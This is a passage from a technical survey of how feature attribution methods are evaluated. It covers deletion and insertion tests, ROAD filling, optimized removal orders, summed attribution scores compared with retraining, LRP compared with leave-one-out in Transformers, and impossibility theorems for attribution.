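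An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the most important patches first. Reading the lower row from right to left gives its curve: 0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9. Wang and Wang (2024) prove in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations* that insertion in this order is equivalent to deletion in the reverse order. In practice the two often differ because experimenters fill in the missing pixels differently for each test. Many delete pixels by painting them a plain colour but insert them into a blurred copy of the image, because the model might classify an oval cluster of real pixels on a grey background as a balloon.

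For text, the usual measures are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If R is the set of words that an explanation selects and s is the probability of the predicted class, then

comprehensiveness = s(whole text) − s(text without R)

sufficiency = s(whole text) − s(R alone)

An explanation is better when its comprehensiveness is high and its sufficiency is low. An explanation that scores better than another on one measure can score worse on the other, as with the two pairs of words in Camburu's film review. When the explanation is a ranking, the experimenter has to choose how many words to select. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) repeats the calculation for the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the words that support the prediction. Comprehensiveness averaged over these percentages is essentially the AOPC.

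### Starting with the most or the least relevant features

Researchers call the two removal orders "most relevant first" and "least relevant first". The order can reverse a method's ranking. In one comparison of three methods in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024), Integrated Gradients came first in two of four set-ups and last in the other two, depending on the removal order and what replaced the removed features.

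They trace much of the problem to the result for random removal. Suppose the filling quickly ruins the image, so that random removal gives an area of 0.2. Since areas lie between 0 and 1, a ranking can beat random by at most 0.2 when the most relevant features are removed first, but by up to 0.8 when they are removed last. If a gentler filling raises the random area to 0.7, these limits become 0.7 and 0.3. When the limit is low, small chance differences can change how the methods rank.

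Blücher and colleagues tested five attribution methods and a random control on 100 ImageNet photographs in 40 set-ups, combining five fillings, four patch sizes and two versions of ResNet-50. They obtained 17 different rankings of the methods when they removed the most relevant features first, and 23 when they removed the least relevant first. Subtracting one area from the other, which gives 0.66 − 0.40 = 0.26 in the four-patch example, reduced the number of rankings to seven. The remaining disagreements concerned neighbouring or low-ranked methods. A random ordering of features has the same expected area in both directions, so its expected score is zero whatever the filling. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tried the combined score on more methods and fillings and found it less stable than Blücher and colleagues had.

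Wang and Wang also recommend scoring a ranking by the difference between the two areas. If only one order is practical, they prefer removing the least relevant features first. When the most relevant features are removed first, a ranking scores well whenever the output collapses, which can happen because the evidence is gone or because the model no longer recognizes the image. When the least relevant features are removed first, a ranking scores well only if the output stays high, so damage to the image lowers the score.

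Picard and colleagues' results seem to contradict Wang and Wang's objection but do not refute it. They measured how far each altered image was from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images close to it. But the deletion score is a sum of probabilities, so steps after the output has collapsed add almost nothing. Most of the score therefore comes from the first few steps, whatever caused the collapse, and the measurement does not show that lost information was the cause. It does reveal a weakness in insertion, which favours maps that quickly turn an empty image into one the model can handle.

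### Filling the gap

Filling a patch with a plain colour removes it completely but looks unnatural. Blurring looks more natural but leaves some of the information. Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods with 11 fillings on ImageNet and found that the methods' ranking on the deletion test depended heavily on the filling. They also proved that this can happen in linear models. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input are among the optimal methods if removal sets a feature to zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad are optimal if it adds uniform noise.

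For example, the model f = 3a + b outputs 8 when a = 1 and b = 5. Setting a to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting b to zero lowers it by 5, so gradient × input is correct to rank b higher for this kind of removal. If each feature is instead reduced by 1, the output falls by 3 for a and by 1 for b, and the plain gradient correctly ranks a higher.

Cai and colleagues therefore object to choosing the values that replace removed features separately from the attribution method. Integrated Gradients scores, for example, depend on the method's baseline, so a test that uses other replacement values measures a different change. Using each method's own baseline would avoid this, but the test would then differ between methods with different baselines.

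Whether a filling is neutral also depends on the model. Blücher and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 networks that had been trained differently. One remained confident in the right class even when grey patches covered much of the image, apparently because training had made it insensitive to them. The other's confidence fell much faster. Picard and colleagues replaced entire images with a filling and found that, for most fillings, the network still confidently predicted some class.

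When gaps are filled with pieces of other photographs, each piece looks natural, but the combination disrupts the model's predictions. Generated content usually fits much better. In Blücher and colleagues' experiments, filling the gaps with a diffusion model preserved the most confidence in the original class, and the results resembled those of a vision transformer that skips the missing patches. Blücher and colleagues take high confidence after random removal as a sign that the altered images are reliable inputs.

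However, the confidence can also stay high because the filling restores the evidence. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognizes huskies by the snow in the background. If an experimenter removes the snow, a generative model will probably paint in more snow, and it may also add snow if the dog is removed. A correct explanation would then look wrong. For each network, they instead synthesize one image that brings the activations in the second-to-last layer close to zero, and they take all fillings from that image. These fillings balanced removing information and staying close to the training data better than the others they tested, although the optimization is not guaranteed to find the best such image.

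Larger patches reduce the problem. Wang and Wang removed random parts of photographs and found that, for the same total area, confidence fell faster with small patches than with large ones. The difference between zero filling and blurring also shrank as the patches grew. With patches of 32 × 32 pixels, Grad-CAM's combined score on a ResNet-18 was 16.2 with either zeros or the mean, and 17.4 with blurring. But patches this large leave only 49 features per image, so the test cannot check finer detail in the map.

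### ROAD

ROAD (remove and debias) fills gaps from the surrounding pixels. Rong and colleagues designed it mainly to hide the mask, which a retrained model could otherwise use to predict the label, but they found that it also made retraining less necessary. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

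If a neighbour is missing too, its value is another unknown. Suppose p and q are adjacent missing pixels, and their known neighbours contribute 0.5 to p and 0.4 to q. Then p = 0.5 + q/6 and q = 0.4 + p/6, which gives p ≈ 0.58 and q ≈ 0.50. A large gap produces one equation per missing pixel, but each equation contains at most nine unknowns. Most coefficients are therefore zero, and a computer can solve the system quickly even for thousands of pixels. ROAD then adds a little random noise so that a model cannot recognize filled pixels by their exact relation to their neighbours.

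Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 with and without retraining. The table gives the rank correlations between the results.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | ROAD filling |
|---|---|---|
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| Both orders of removal, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
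| Both orders of removal, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |

Evaluating one method took 3,903 seconds with ROAR and 33 seconds with ROAD. A plain deletion test with a fixed colour took 18 seconds, so solving the equations adds little time.

The agreement is in how the methods rank, and the accuracies still differ. With half of the pixels removed, as selected by SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients, a retrained network reached 67.5% accuracy with ROAD filling and the original network reached 45.6%. With fixed-colour filling, they reached 75.0% and 14.7%. ROAD therefore reduces the distribution shift considerably but does not eliminate it, and it cannot replace retraining when an experimenter needs the accuracy itself.

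The high correlations also come from comparing ROAD with retraining on images filled in the same way. ROAD's correlation with the original ROAR, which fills removed pixels with a fixed colour, was only 0.66 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on the dish photographs of Food-101. Most of this gap probably comes from the filling, because retraining with ROAD's filling had correlations with ROAR of only 0.68 and 0.48. Disagreeing with ROAR is not necessarily a fault, since mask leakage distorts ROAR's rankings.

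On Food-101, skipping retraining again changed the rankings little, with a correlation of 0.81 for either order of removal. But the two orders no longer agreed. Without retraining, the correlation between them was 0.32 with a fixed colour and −0.03 with ROAD's filling. Rong and colleagues note that the curves were often so close that tiny differences could change the ranking, and that the two orders may measure different strengths. If the curves are that close, a ROAD ranking of these eight methods on Food-101 is weak evidence of which is better.

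They also tried a generative network, which hid the mask even better. On CIFAR-10, the correlations between its rankings with and without retraining were 0.84 and 0.90, about as high as ROAD's. But it added patterns that were not in the original, such as new markings on a dog, and without retraining the correlation between its two orders was −0.07.

Wang and Wang object to validating a test by checking whether a few chosen attribution methods keep their order, because the result depends on which methods are chosen. The eight methods used to validate ROAD were all versions of Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation. The noise check behind F-Fidelity is stronger in this respect because the experimenters know the right order in advance. ROAD also shares ROAR's preference for blurry maps, which neither kind of agreement would reveal.

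### Regression and tables

A classifier's probability usually starts near 1 and falls towards 0, but a regression model's predictions have no such fixed range. Hama and colleagues therefore measure the area between the curve and a straight line joining its endpoints. Suppose a model values one house at 100 and another at 60, and an experimenter replaces the first house's two features with the second's, one at a time. After the first replacement, the straight line is at 80. If the prediction has dropped to 70, the curve is 10 below the line, which suggests that the ranking put the more influential feature first.

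If each feature adds a separate amount to the prediction, the area for a random ranking averages zero. Interactions between features can shift this average, but the area between the deletion and insertion curves still averages zero under a random ranking, for the same reason that Blücher and colleagues' combined score does.

Hama and colleagues compared six attribution methods on Bangalore house prices and on the electron collision data they also used for ROAR. Kernel SHAP did best overall, and Integrated Gradients came close and ran much faster. Almost all the inputs in the house price data are yes-or-no variables, which are awkward for Integrated Gradients because it evaluates the model at values between yes and no. Treating these variables as continuous worked well enough.

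Kernel SHAP's success is unsurprising when features contribute separately, because a feature's Shapley value is then exactly the change that the test measures when it replaces that feature. Hama and colleagues prove that sorting by Shapley value gives the best possible score in this case and for logistic regression. When features interact in more complicated ways, the Shapley order can be suboptimal.

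### Optimizing the score directly

A deletion score depends only on the order of removal, so a computer can search for the best order without an attribution method. Wang and Wang call their search TRACE. They prove that finding the best order is NP-hard, and there are about 6 × 10^62 ways to order 49 patches, so they use simulated annealing. This method repeatedly swaps two patches in the order. It keeps every swap that improves the score and occasionally keeps one that does not, to avoid getting stuck at an order that no single swap can improve.

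To check the results, they divided images into 16 patches and found the best set of patches to remove at every size, which takes at most 65,536 queries per image. No removal order can do better than these sets, and the curves for TRACE's orders almost coincide with theirs. For these images, a single ranking can therefore be almost as good as the best set of every size. Cover and Van Campenhout's theorem shows that this need not hold for retrained models.

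The table compares TRACE with eight attribution methods, using 49 patches and filling removed patches with zeros. Each figure is the area when the least relevant patches are removed first minus the area when the most relevant are removed first. The areas are summed over the removal steps instead of averaged.

| Network | TRACE | Best attribution method | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 31.7 | 16.2 | 10.3 |
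| VGG-16 | 31.3 | 18.8 | 13.7 |
| AlexNet | 21.8 | 8.1 | 6.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 35.3 | 19.8 | 12.2 |

So even the best attribution methods reach little more than half of the attainable score. As with the searches by Hase and colleagues, the attribution method that scores highest on such a test has not necessarily found the features whose removal does the most damage.

Wang and Wang consider the optimal order the true explanation of how deletion affects the model. Cai and colleagues see it as a warning, because an order that maximizes the change in output need not reflect how the model handles ordinary images. Wang and Wang's results partly support this objection. When they optimized only for removing the most relevant patches first, the maps became noisy as the patches got smaller. The patches this order removed last also mattered, since the output fell quickly when they were removed first.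 Orders optimized for the combined score did well in both directions, so the objection is weaker for them.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) presents Ra-NEM, which trains a network to predict rankings with a good combined score. Once trained, the network produces a ranking for each new image without a search. Across four image classifiers, Ra-NEM had an average score of 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE. RISE tests thousands of random masks per image and took about 3,000 times as long. Ra-NEM was best on three classifiers but fifth on VGG-16. On the ConvNeXt classifier, its score ranged from 0.261 with blurring to 0.466 with zeros, but it scored higher than RISE and Integrated Gradients with every filling.

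A high deletion score is weak evidence for a method trained to achieve it. Møller and colleagues therefore also report other checks. For instance, they randomize the classifier's weights and find that Ra-NEM's maps change, as they should. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a more extreme case, Fake-CAM, whose maps are plainly wrong but can outscore leading methods on existing measures.

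### How far the tests agree

ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion usually do not rank methods in the same order in the comparisons that the same survey collects. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, studied such disagreements with 17 methods and 20 measures. Eleven of the measures, including deletion, insertion, ROAD and sufficiency, concern faithfulness, and the other nine concern robustness or complexity.

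For each method, Klein and colleagues tested whether measures of the same property gave it more consistent ranks than chance would. On images, the measures passed this test in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and a related version of SHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for four other methods, including gradient × input. That is not much better than the 10% expected from random ranks. The type of network and the dataset made little difference. Klein and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad and VarGrad did not substantially improve faithfulness, whereas VarGrad was among the clear winners in Hooker and colleagues' ROAR experiments.

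Agreement alone would not prove that the measures are right. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) tests them on decision trees, where the correct explanation is known because anyone can read the tree's reasoning. In experiments on 52,000 images, even the best measure was 30% away from the value that a perfect explanation should receive, and the study concludes that current measures are not reliable enough for real use. This conclusion may be too broad for neural networks, since a tree's output can jump when one value crosses a threshold, but the measures should at least work on a model this simple.

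The disagreement also makes it easy to manipulate results. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) counts at least three settings that an experimenter must choose in any faithfulness measure. Someone who wants to promote a new attribution method can try many combinations and publish the one in which the method does best.

Shanklin and colleagues think that measures of faithfulness can disagree without any of them being in error, because "faithful" is an incomplete requirement that each measure completes differently. Sufficiency tests whether the selected words are enough for a prediction, and comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on them, so both can be correct when they favour different explanations. The purpose of an explanation can be a reason to choose one measure over the other. For example, a lender's notice to a rejected applicant has a prescribed form and purpose,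 which justify some choices but leave others open.

This defence works less well for the filling. Someone who asks why a model classified a photograph as a husky rarely wants to know what would happen if part of it were grey rather than blurred. When the question doesn't determine which filling to use, the experimenter can run the test with several and report how much the ranking changes. Klein and colleagues similarly recommend using many measures and publishing the spread of each method's ranks along with the average.

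## Attribution scores used in place of retraining

Even a deletion test has to run the model again for every subset it examines. The proxy that needs the least computation avoids this by adding up attribution scores. An experimenter scores each feature once and uses the sum over a subset as that subset's importance. For a neural network, computing the scores takes one or a few passes through the model, and each further subset requires only addition. Finding the best k features is also easy, because they are the k features with the highest scores.

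Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, write the assumption behind this as

u(S) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ ≈ v(S)

where the sum runs over the features in S, φᵢ is the score of feature i, and φ₀ is a constant. With 20 features, 21 numbers then have to reproduce more than a million subset values. They can do so exactly only if each feature adds the same amount to every subset, which is rare.

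### What the sum loses

The exclusive-or and duplicate datasets show the problem. In both, accuracy rises from 50% with neither feature to 100% with both, a gain of 50 points. The table lists three ways of scoring the features and the gain each predicts for the pair.

| Basis of the score | Exclusive-or: each feature | Exclusive-or: sum | Duplicates: each feature | Duplicates: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
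| Loss when left out | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain on its own | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Shapley value | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the correct total, as they always do. But they are the same for both datasets, so nobody can tell from the scores which dataset they describe. For feature A alone, they imply an accuracy of 75%, while a retrained model reaches 50% with the exclusive-or label and 100% with duplicates.

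Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, study the same problem for single predictions of a fixed model. A method satisfies their condition, Sensitivity-n, if for every set S of n features

Σ Rᵢ = F(x) − F(x without S)

where Rᵢ is the score of feature i and the sum runs over S. They prove that five common methods, including Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, satisfy this for every n only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task.

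For other models, they measured how well the two sides correlate, using 100 random subsets of each size for each input. Occlusion, which scores each feature by setting only that feature to zero, was best for small subsets and got steadily worse as the subsets grew. Integrated Gradients was better for large ones. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) uses a variant for images that removes whole segments instead of scattered pixels.

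The error depends on how many features are removed. For example, if a model outputs the product of d features, all equal to 1, removing one or more of them changes the output from 1 to 0. The scores that minimize the squared error over all subsets are 2/(d + 1) each, or 0.095 for 20 features. If ten features are removed, their scores add up to 0.95, close to the true change of 1. If one is removed, its score is 0.095, less than a tenth of the true change.

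The squared error summed over all subsets is 2^d/(d + 1) − 1. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports closely matching calculations for up to 20 features, conjectures that the total error grows exponentially, and argues for scoring groups of features instead. The total grows because the number of subsets does, but the average error per subset shrinks. Most subsets contain about half of the features, and the sum of the scores happens to be accurate for subsets of that size. A test on randomly drawn subsets can therefore give good results even if the scores badly mispredict the effect of removing one or two features.

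### How well the sums predict retrained accuracy

Covert and colleagues compared summed attribution scores with the results of retraining. For each of five datasets, they generated several thousand feature subsets, trained a model on each, and correlated the models' performance with the total scores of their features. Their method, SAGE, computes Shapley values for the predictive performance of one fixed model. The univariate scores come from models trained on a single feature, and the leave-one-out scores come from models retrained with one feature removed.

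| Scores | Bank marketing | Bicycle hire | Credit quality | Breast cancer genes | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.994 | 0.982 | 0.957 | 0.861 | 0.487 |
| Permutation importance | 0.992 | 0.980 | 0.957 | 0.858 | 0.486 |
| Univariate | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.872 | 0.487 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.978 | 0.965 | 0.262 | −0.037 | −0.454 |

This is the best evidence for adding up scores. On the bank and bicycle data, the summed scores from all four methods predict the performance of retrained models almost perfectly, presumably because each feature contributes mostly separate information. On MNIST, the best correlation is 0.487, so the sum accounts for only 24% of the variance.

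The leave-one-out row shows that adding up individual pixel scores fails even when the scores come from retraining. Removing a single pixel hardly affects a retrained MNIST model, so the scores are almost entirely noise, and their sum gives a prediction in the wrong direction.

Subset size may explain part of the high correlations. A larger subset usually has a higher total score and gives a more accurate model, so even identical scores for all features would produce a positive correlation if the sizes vary. The MNIST column is suggestive, because SAGE, permutation importance and univariate scores have almost the same correlation there, although the permutation scores were noisy and negative for many pixels in the centre of the image, where the digits are. Correlations among subsets of equal size would be more informative.

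A fixed neural network can also be nearly additive. Ancona and colleagues trained a shallow network on IMDB film reviews, and each word contributed to the network's output almost independently of its context. All their attribution methods gave equivalent scores for this network, and the sum of the removed words' scores predicted the effect of removing them almost perfectly for nearly every number of words.

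### Cancellation and saturation

In less convenient models, a feature can matter a great deal and still score zero. Cai and colleagues give the example

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)²

at the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline. The gradient with respect to x₁ is 2(x₁ − x₂). Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the two features are always equal, so the gradient is zero all the way and both features score zero. Yet setting either feature to zero changes the output from 0 to 1.

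Shapley values have the same problem here. Adding x₁ to the baseline raises the output by 1, and adding it after x₂ lowers the output by 1, so its average contribution is zero. The output is 0 at both the input and the baseline, so any method that treats the two features alike and has scores that sum to the change in output must give both features zero. Ranking by absolute value doesn't help either, since both scores are still zero.

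Saturation is a different problem, in which plain gradients miss a feature once its effect has levelled off. Integrated Gradients was designed to solve it, but the usual approximation, which samples the gradient at points along a path from a baseline to the input, can fail when the output is flat for most of that path. If the output reaches its final value after 2% of the path and stays there, 25 evenly spaced samples starting at 4% will all be zero. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) therefore computes attributions on the part of the path where the output changes rapidly.

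Cai and colleagues suggest that plateaus and cancellation may both explain why Integrated Gradients did little better than random on SwinT, the image transformer in their fine-tuning tests. Its results there were close to those of gradient × input, which uses only the gradient at the final image, as one would expect if a plateau dominated the path. Their evidence for cancellation is that adding noise along the path improved the results considerably. They argue that the noise reveals the interactions by averaging over many paths. That may happen in real images, but it can't help in their own example, where the noisy gradients still average to zero.

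Experimenters can detect the sampling error by checking whether the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), as they should. The check does not detect cancellation, because cancellation leaves the sum correct.

### SHAP and Shapley values from retrained models

SHAP applies the Shapley formula to one fixed model's outputs, averaged over filled-in values, instead of to the accuracy of retrained models. SAGE also uses one fixed model but measures its performance, which makes it the closer relative of retraining. If f is the fixed model, its prediction from the features in S is

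f_S(x_S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

the average output over all inputs that share those feature values. A retrained model would instead learn the best prediction it can make from S. Covert and colleagues prove that the two approaches give every subset the same value if f is already the best possible predictor and the loss is squared error or cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

Real models fall short of this, and an invented example shows the effect. Let the outcome be X₁ + X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are independent and each has variance 1, and let X₃ be a copy of X₁. An undertrained model outputs X₁ as its prediction and ignores X₂ and X₃. The table gives the Shapley values for the reduction in mean squared error.

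| Feature | Retrained models | Fixed model, correlations respected | Fixed model, correlations ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, used by the model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| X₂, useful but ignored by the model | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X₃, unused copy of X₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Retraining shows that X₂ is the most valuable feature. No method that queries only the fixed model can detect this, because the model's output never depends on X₂. The copy, X₃, gets credit from the fixed model only if the values filled in for removed features preserve the correlations between features.

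The middle column is closer to retraining, but in practice SAGE draws the missing values independently of the known ones, as in the last column. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the scores reflect the model's mechanism more and the information in the data less. If the goal is to explain the model, the last column arguably gives the right answer.

Neither version is automatically suitable for choosing features. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen give counterexamples showing that the Shapley axioms do not guarantee a good subset. Sarpong and Commey cite these counterexamples and treat using such scores to select features as a separate modelling decision.

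### Permutation importance and unfamiliar rows

Permutation importance, which shuffles one column at a time, needs no retraining, and in the comparison above it did almost as well as SAGE. But when columns are related, shuffling creates rows unlike any in the data, such as one that pairs an adult's height with a baby's weight. The model then has to extrapolate, and its errors may be a poor measure of the feature's importance.

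Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, propose a test for this in random forests. It has four steps.

1. Add a column of random numbers, which is unrelated to everything else, and train the forest.
2. Shuffle a feature. Each tree sends an altered row to one of its leaves, which also contains some training rows. Measure the average distance between the altered row and those training rows.
3. Do the same after shuffling the random column.
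4. Test whether the distances from step 2 differ from those in step 3 by more than chance would explain.

A low p-value means that the forest is extrapolating and that the feature's importance score is unreliable.

In one simulation, the outcome was the sum of eight features plus noise, and two features had a correlation of 0.75. The p-values for these two were mostly between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the medians for the independent features were well above 0.5. The test also detected the dependence between two uncorrelated features, the sine and cosine of the same angle. The results were less clear for correlations of only 0.25, where the middle half of the p-values ran from about 0.3 to 0.7.

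Foote and Krizanc use conditional permutation importance as their ground truth, which shuffles a feature only among rows where related features have similar values. In a simulation with two groups of three correlated features and two independent features, ordinary permutation importance ranked the independent features last, while the conditional version ranked them first.

Extrapolation can't explain this whole difference, because the two scores measure different things. If a linear model had learned the sum perfectly and all features had the same variance, ordinary permutation would give all eight features the same score. Conditional permutation would give a feature from a group of three with correlations of 0.75 only about 36% of an independent feature's score, because the other two features in the group largely predict it. The scores should therefore differ even when the model handles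 the shuffled rows correctly, so the low p-values are better evidence of extrapolation than the difference between the scores.

The test becomes unreliable when there are many features, because distances between rows become too similar. In datasets with 50 to 150 rows, the p-values for correlated features rose as the number of features went from 10 to 250, whichever distance measure Foote and Krizanc used. They suggest first combining the features into a few groups. They consider retraining without each feature more robust, but too computationally demanding for data such as gene measurements with thousands of columns.

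### Approximating leave-one-out scores in Transformers

Leave-one-out scores can also be computed without retraining, by hiding each word of a text in turn and running the original model once per word. This takes much less computation than retraining but is slow for long texts and large models. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is meant to give similar scores from a single backward pass. It divides the model's output among the units of the layer below, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the words.

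*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the way LRP divides credit among inputs can depend on the order in which the network does its arithmetic. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for Transformers, splits the credit for a product equally between its two factors. Suppose the network computes x₁x₂x₃ with the values 2, 3 and 4, giving an output of 24. If it multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, x₃ receives 12 and the other two receive 6 each. If it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, x₁ receives the 12 instead.

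| Order of calculation | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Score of x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁ × x₂) × x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁ × (x₂ × x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The function is the same in both rows, and setting any one of the three inputs to zero changes the output by 24. The leave-one-out scores are therefore equal and do not depend on the order. Their sum is 72, but removing all three inputs changes the output by only 24, so the scores can't be added to get the joint effect.

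You et al. then compared several methods on BERT, a Transformer for text, using film reviews from SST and IMDB. CP-LRP is a version of LRP that treats the attention weights as constants, so it doesn't pass credit through the softmax function that produces them. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers. The table gives each method's average correlation with leave-one-out scores, followed by its combined deletion score (least relevant first minus most relevant first). Higher is better.

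| Method | SST: correlation | SST: deletion score | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

No method closely matches leave-one-out. CP-LRP comes closest on SST, which suggests that much of AttnLRP's error there arises in the softmax step. You et al. give two reasons for this error. Softmax produces equal, non-zero weights even when its inputs are all equal, and LRP spreads credit over words that contribute nothing. LRP also uses a linear approximation of softmax, which can miss the large effect of removing a word completely. Switching to CP-LRP helped most in the middle and later layers.

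However, correlation with leave-one-out is a questionable standard. On IMDB, both versions of LRP correlate only weakly with leave-one-out but have more than twice its deletion score. This is probably because long reviews often repeat the same opinion, and leave-one-out gives the repeated words low scores. A method can disagree with leave-one-out and still be better at finding a set of words that matter together.

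### Agreement between methods as evidence

Researchers often validate a fast attribution method by showing that its scores correlate with those of an established one. This can show that the fast method approximates the established one well, but not that either is right, because both could miss interactions between features.

Two methods may even be the same calculation. Ancona and colleagues prove that a basic form of LRP is identical to gradient × input in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. A perfect correlation between the two in such a network follows from the algebra and is not evidence that either is faithful. Comparing a method with a reference is useful only if the reference directly measures the quantity of interest. Leave-one-out is a fair reference for the effect of hiding one word, as is the accuracy of retrained models for v(S).

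Disagreement between methods doesn't prove error either, because they may measure different things. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, an investor's capital after ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The gradient ranks the second investment higher, which is the right ranking for deciding where to put the next dollar. But the first contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000, so gradient × input is right to rank it higher when explaining the total. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) classes plain gradients and SmoothGrad as measures of sensitivity and considers them unsuitable for explaining how much each feature contributed to a prediction. There is no reason to expect sums of their scores to predict the effect of removing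 features.

Scores can also differ between models, even when all the models predict well. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) trained five small networks on the same artificial data. All five predicted well, but their SHAP scores for the same input differed. Two features played symmetrical roles in the data, yet four networks ranked one of them higher, and the fifth, which had the second-lowest error, ranked the other higher. Averaging the scores or the ranks still put one above the other, which the data do not support. Laberge and colleagues instead keep only the statements on which all good models agree. In this case, both symmetrical features rank above the remaining two, but are not ranked against each other.

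### Impossibility theorems

Some of these failures are unavoidable. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) covers methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the model's output and its baseline average, and linear if the scores for a model that is a sum of parts are the sums of the parts' scores. If the model comes from a moderately rich class of functions, a condition neural networks easily meet, these scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves.

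A model with a single feature shows why. Suppose its output is 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1. Completeness requires the feature's score to be 1, whatever the model outputs at other points. One model's output might rise steadily from 0 to 1, while another's rises to 2 halfway and is falling at x = 1. A small increase in x would raise the first model's output and lower the second's, but their scores are identical. A rule that uses only the score must therefore answer "it rises" with the same probability p for both models. It is right about the first with probability p and about the second with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, so they cannot both exceed 1/2.

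The theorems apply to tasks such as identifying spurious features or telling a rejected applicant what to change. They show that the scores can fail, but not that they fail for most models. Linear models avoid the problem because a feature has the same effect everywhere. The theorems also matter less for removing features than for making small changes to them. In the single-feature example, the score of 1 is exactly the effect of returning the feature to its baseline. With several features, completeness still guarantees the right answer for removing all of them, but not for removing only some. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly, which can work better than complicated attribution methods. If the task is to measure the effect of removing features from a fixed model, the direct query is a deletion test.

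Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different theorem, about rankings of features across a whole dataset. They checked the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Under the theorem, when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, and does not refer to the sum of the scores.

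To prove this, suppose A and B are interchangeable in the data. Depending on the random seed, training can produce a model that relies more on A or an equally good one that relies more on B. A faithful ranking puts A first for one model and B first for the other, but a stable ranking is the same for both. A stable ranking is therefore unfaithful to one of the models if it orders the pair, and incomplete if it doesn't.

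Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their remedy is to average SHAP scores over many models trained with different seeds and to report a tie when the difference is too small. The number of models they need is about

2.71 × σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the true difference between two features' average scores and σ is the standard deviation of that difference from model to model. If σ is three times Δ, this gives 25 models. The average is far more stable than the scores of one model, and the number of trainings does not grow with the number of subsets. But it is still a list of d scores, and adding them up loses interactions as before.

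### Shortlisting subsets for retraining

Attribution scores are more useful for choosing which subsets to retrain on than for replacing retraining. In *Strategic Inputs*, Zhao, Liu and Parilina (2025) scored the features of ten tabular datasets using a briefly trained model, kept the top 80%, and trained the final model on those. They used permutation importance and ShapG, which estimates Shapley values within small groups of related features. The table shows the average change from models trained on all the features, for four types of neural network.

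| Scores | Classification accuracy | Regression R² |
|---|---|---|
| ShapG | −3.5% | −9.0% |
| Permutation importance | −3.7% | −1.4% |

These losses are noticeable, given that the dropped fifth of the features should have been the least important. Zhao and colleagues did not test dropping a random fifth, so their results don't show how much the scores helped. Average training time fell by only 4% to 19%, because training stopped when a model no longer improved, and models with fewer features sometimes took longer to reach that point.

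Covert and colleagues compared the methods more directly by training MNIST models on only the pixels that each method ranked highest. The models trained on SAGE's highest-ranked pixels were the most accurate. When they used the lowest-ranked pixels instead, univariate scores were best at finding pixels with little predictive power.

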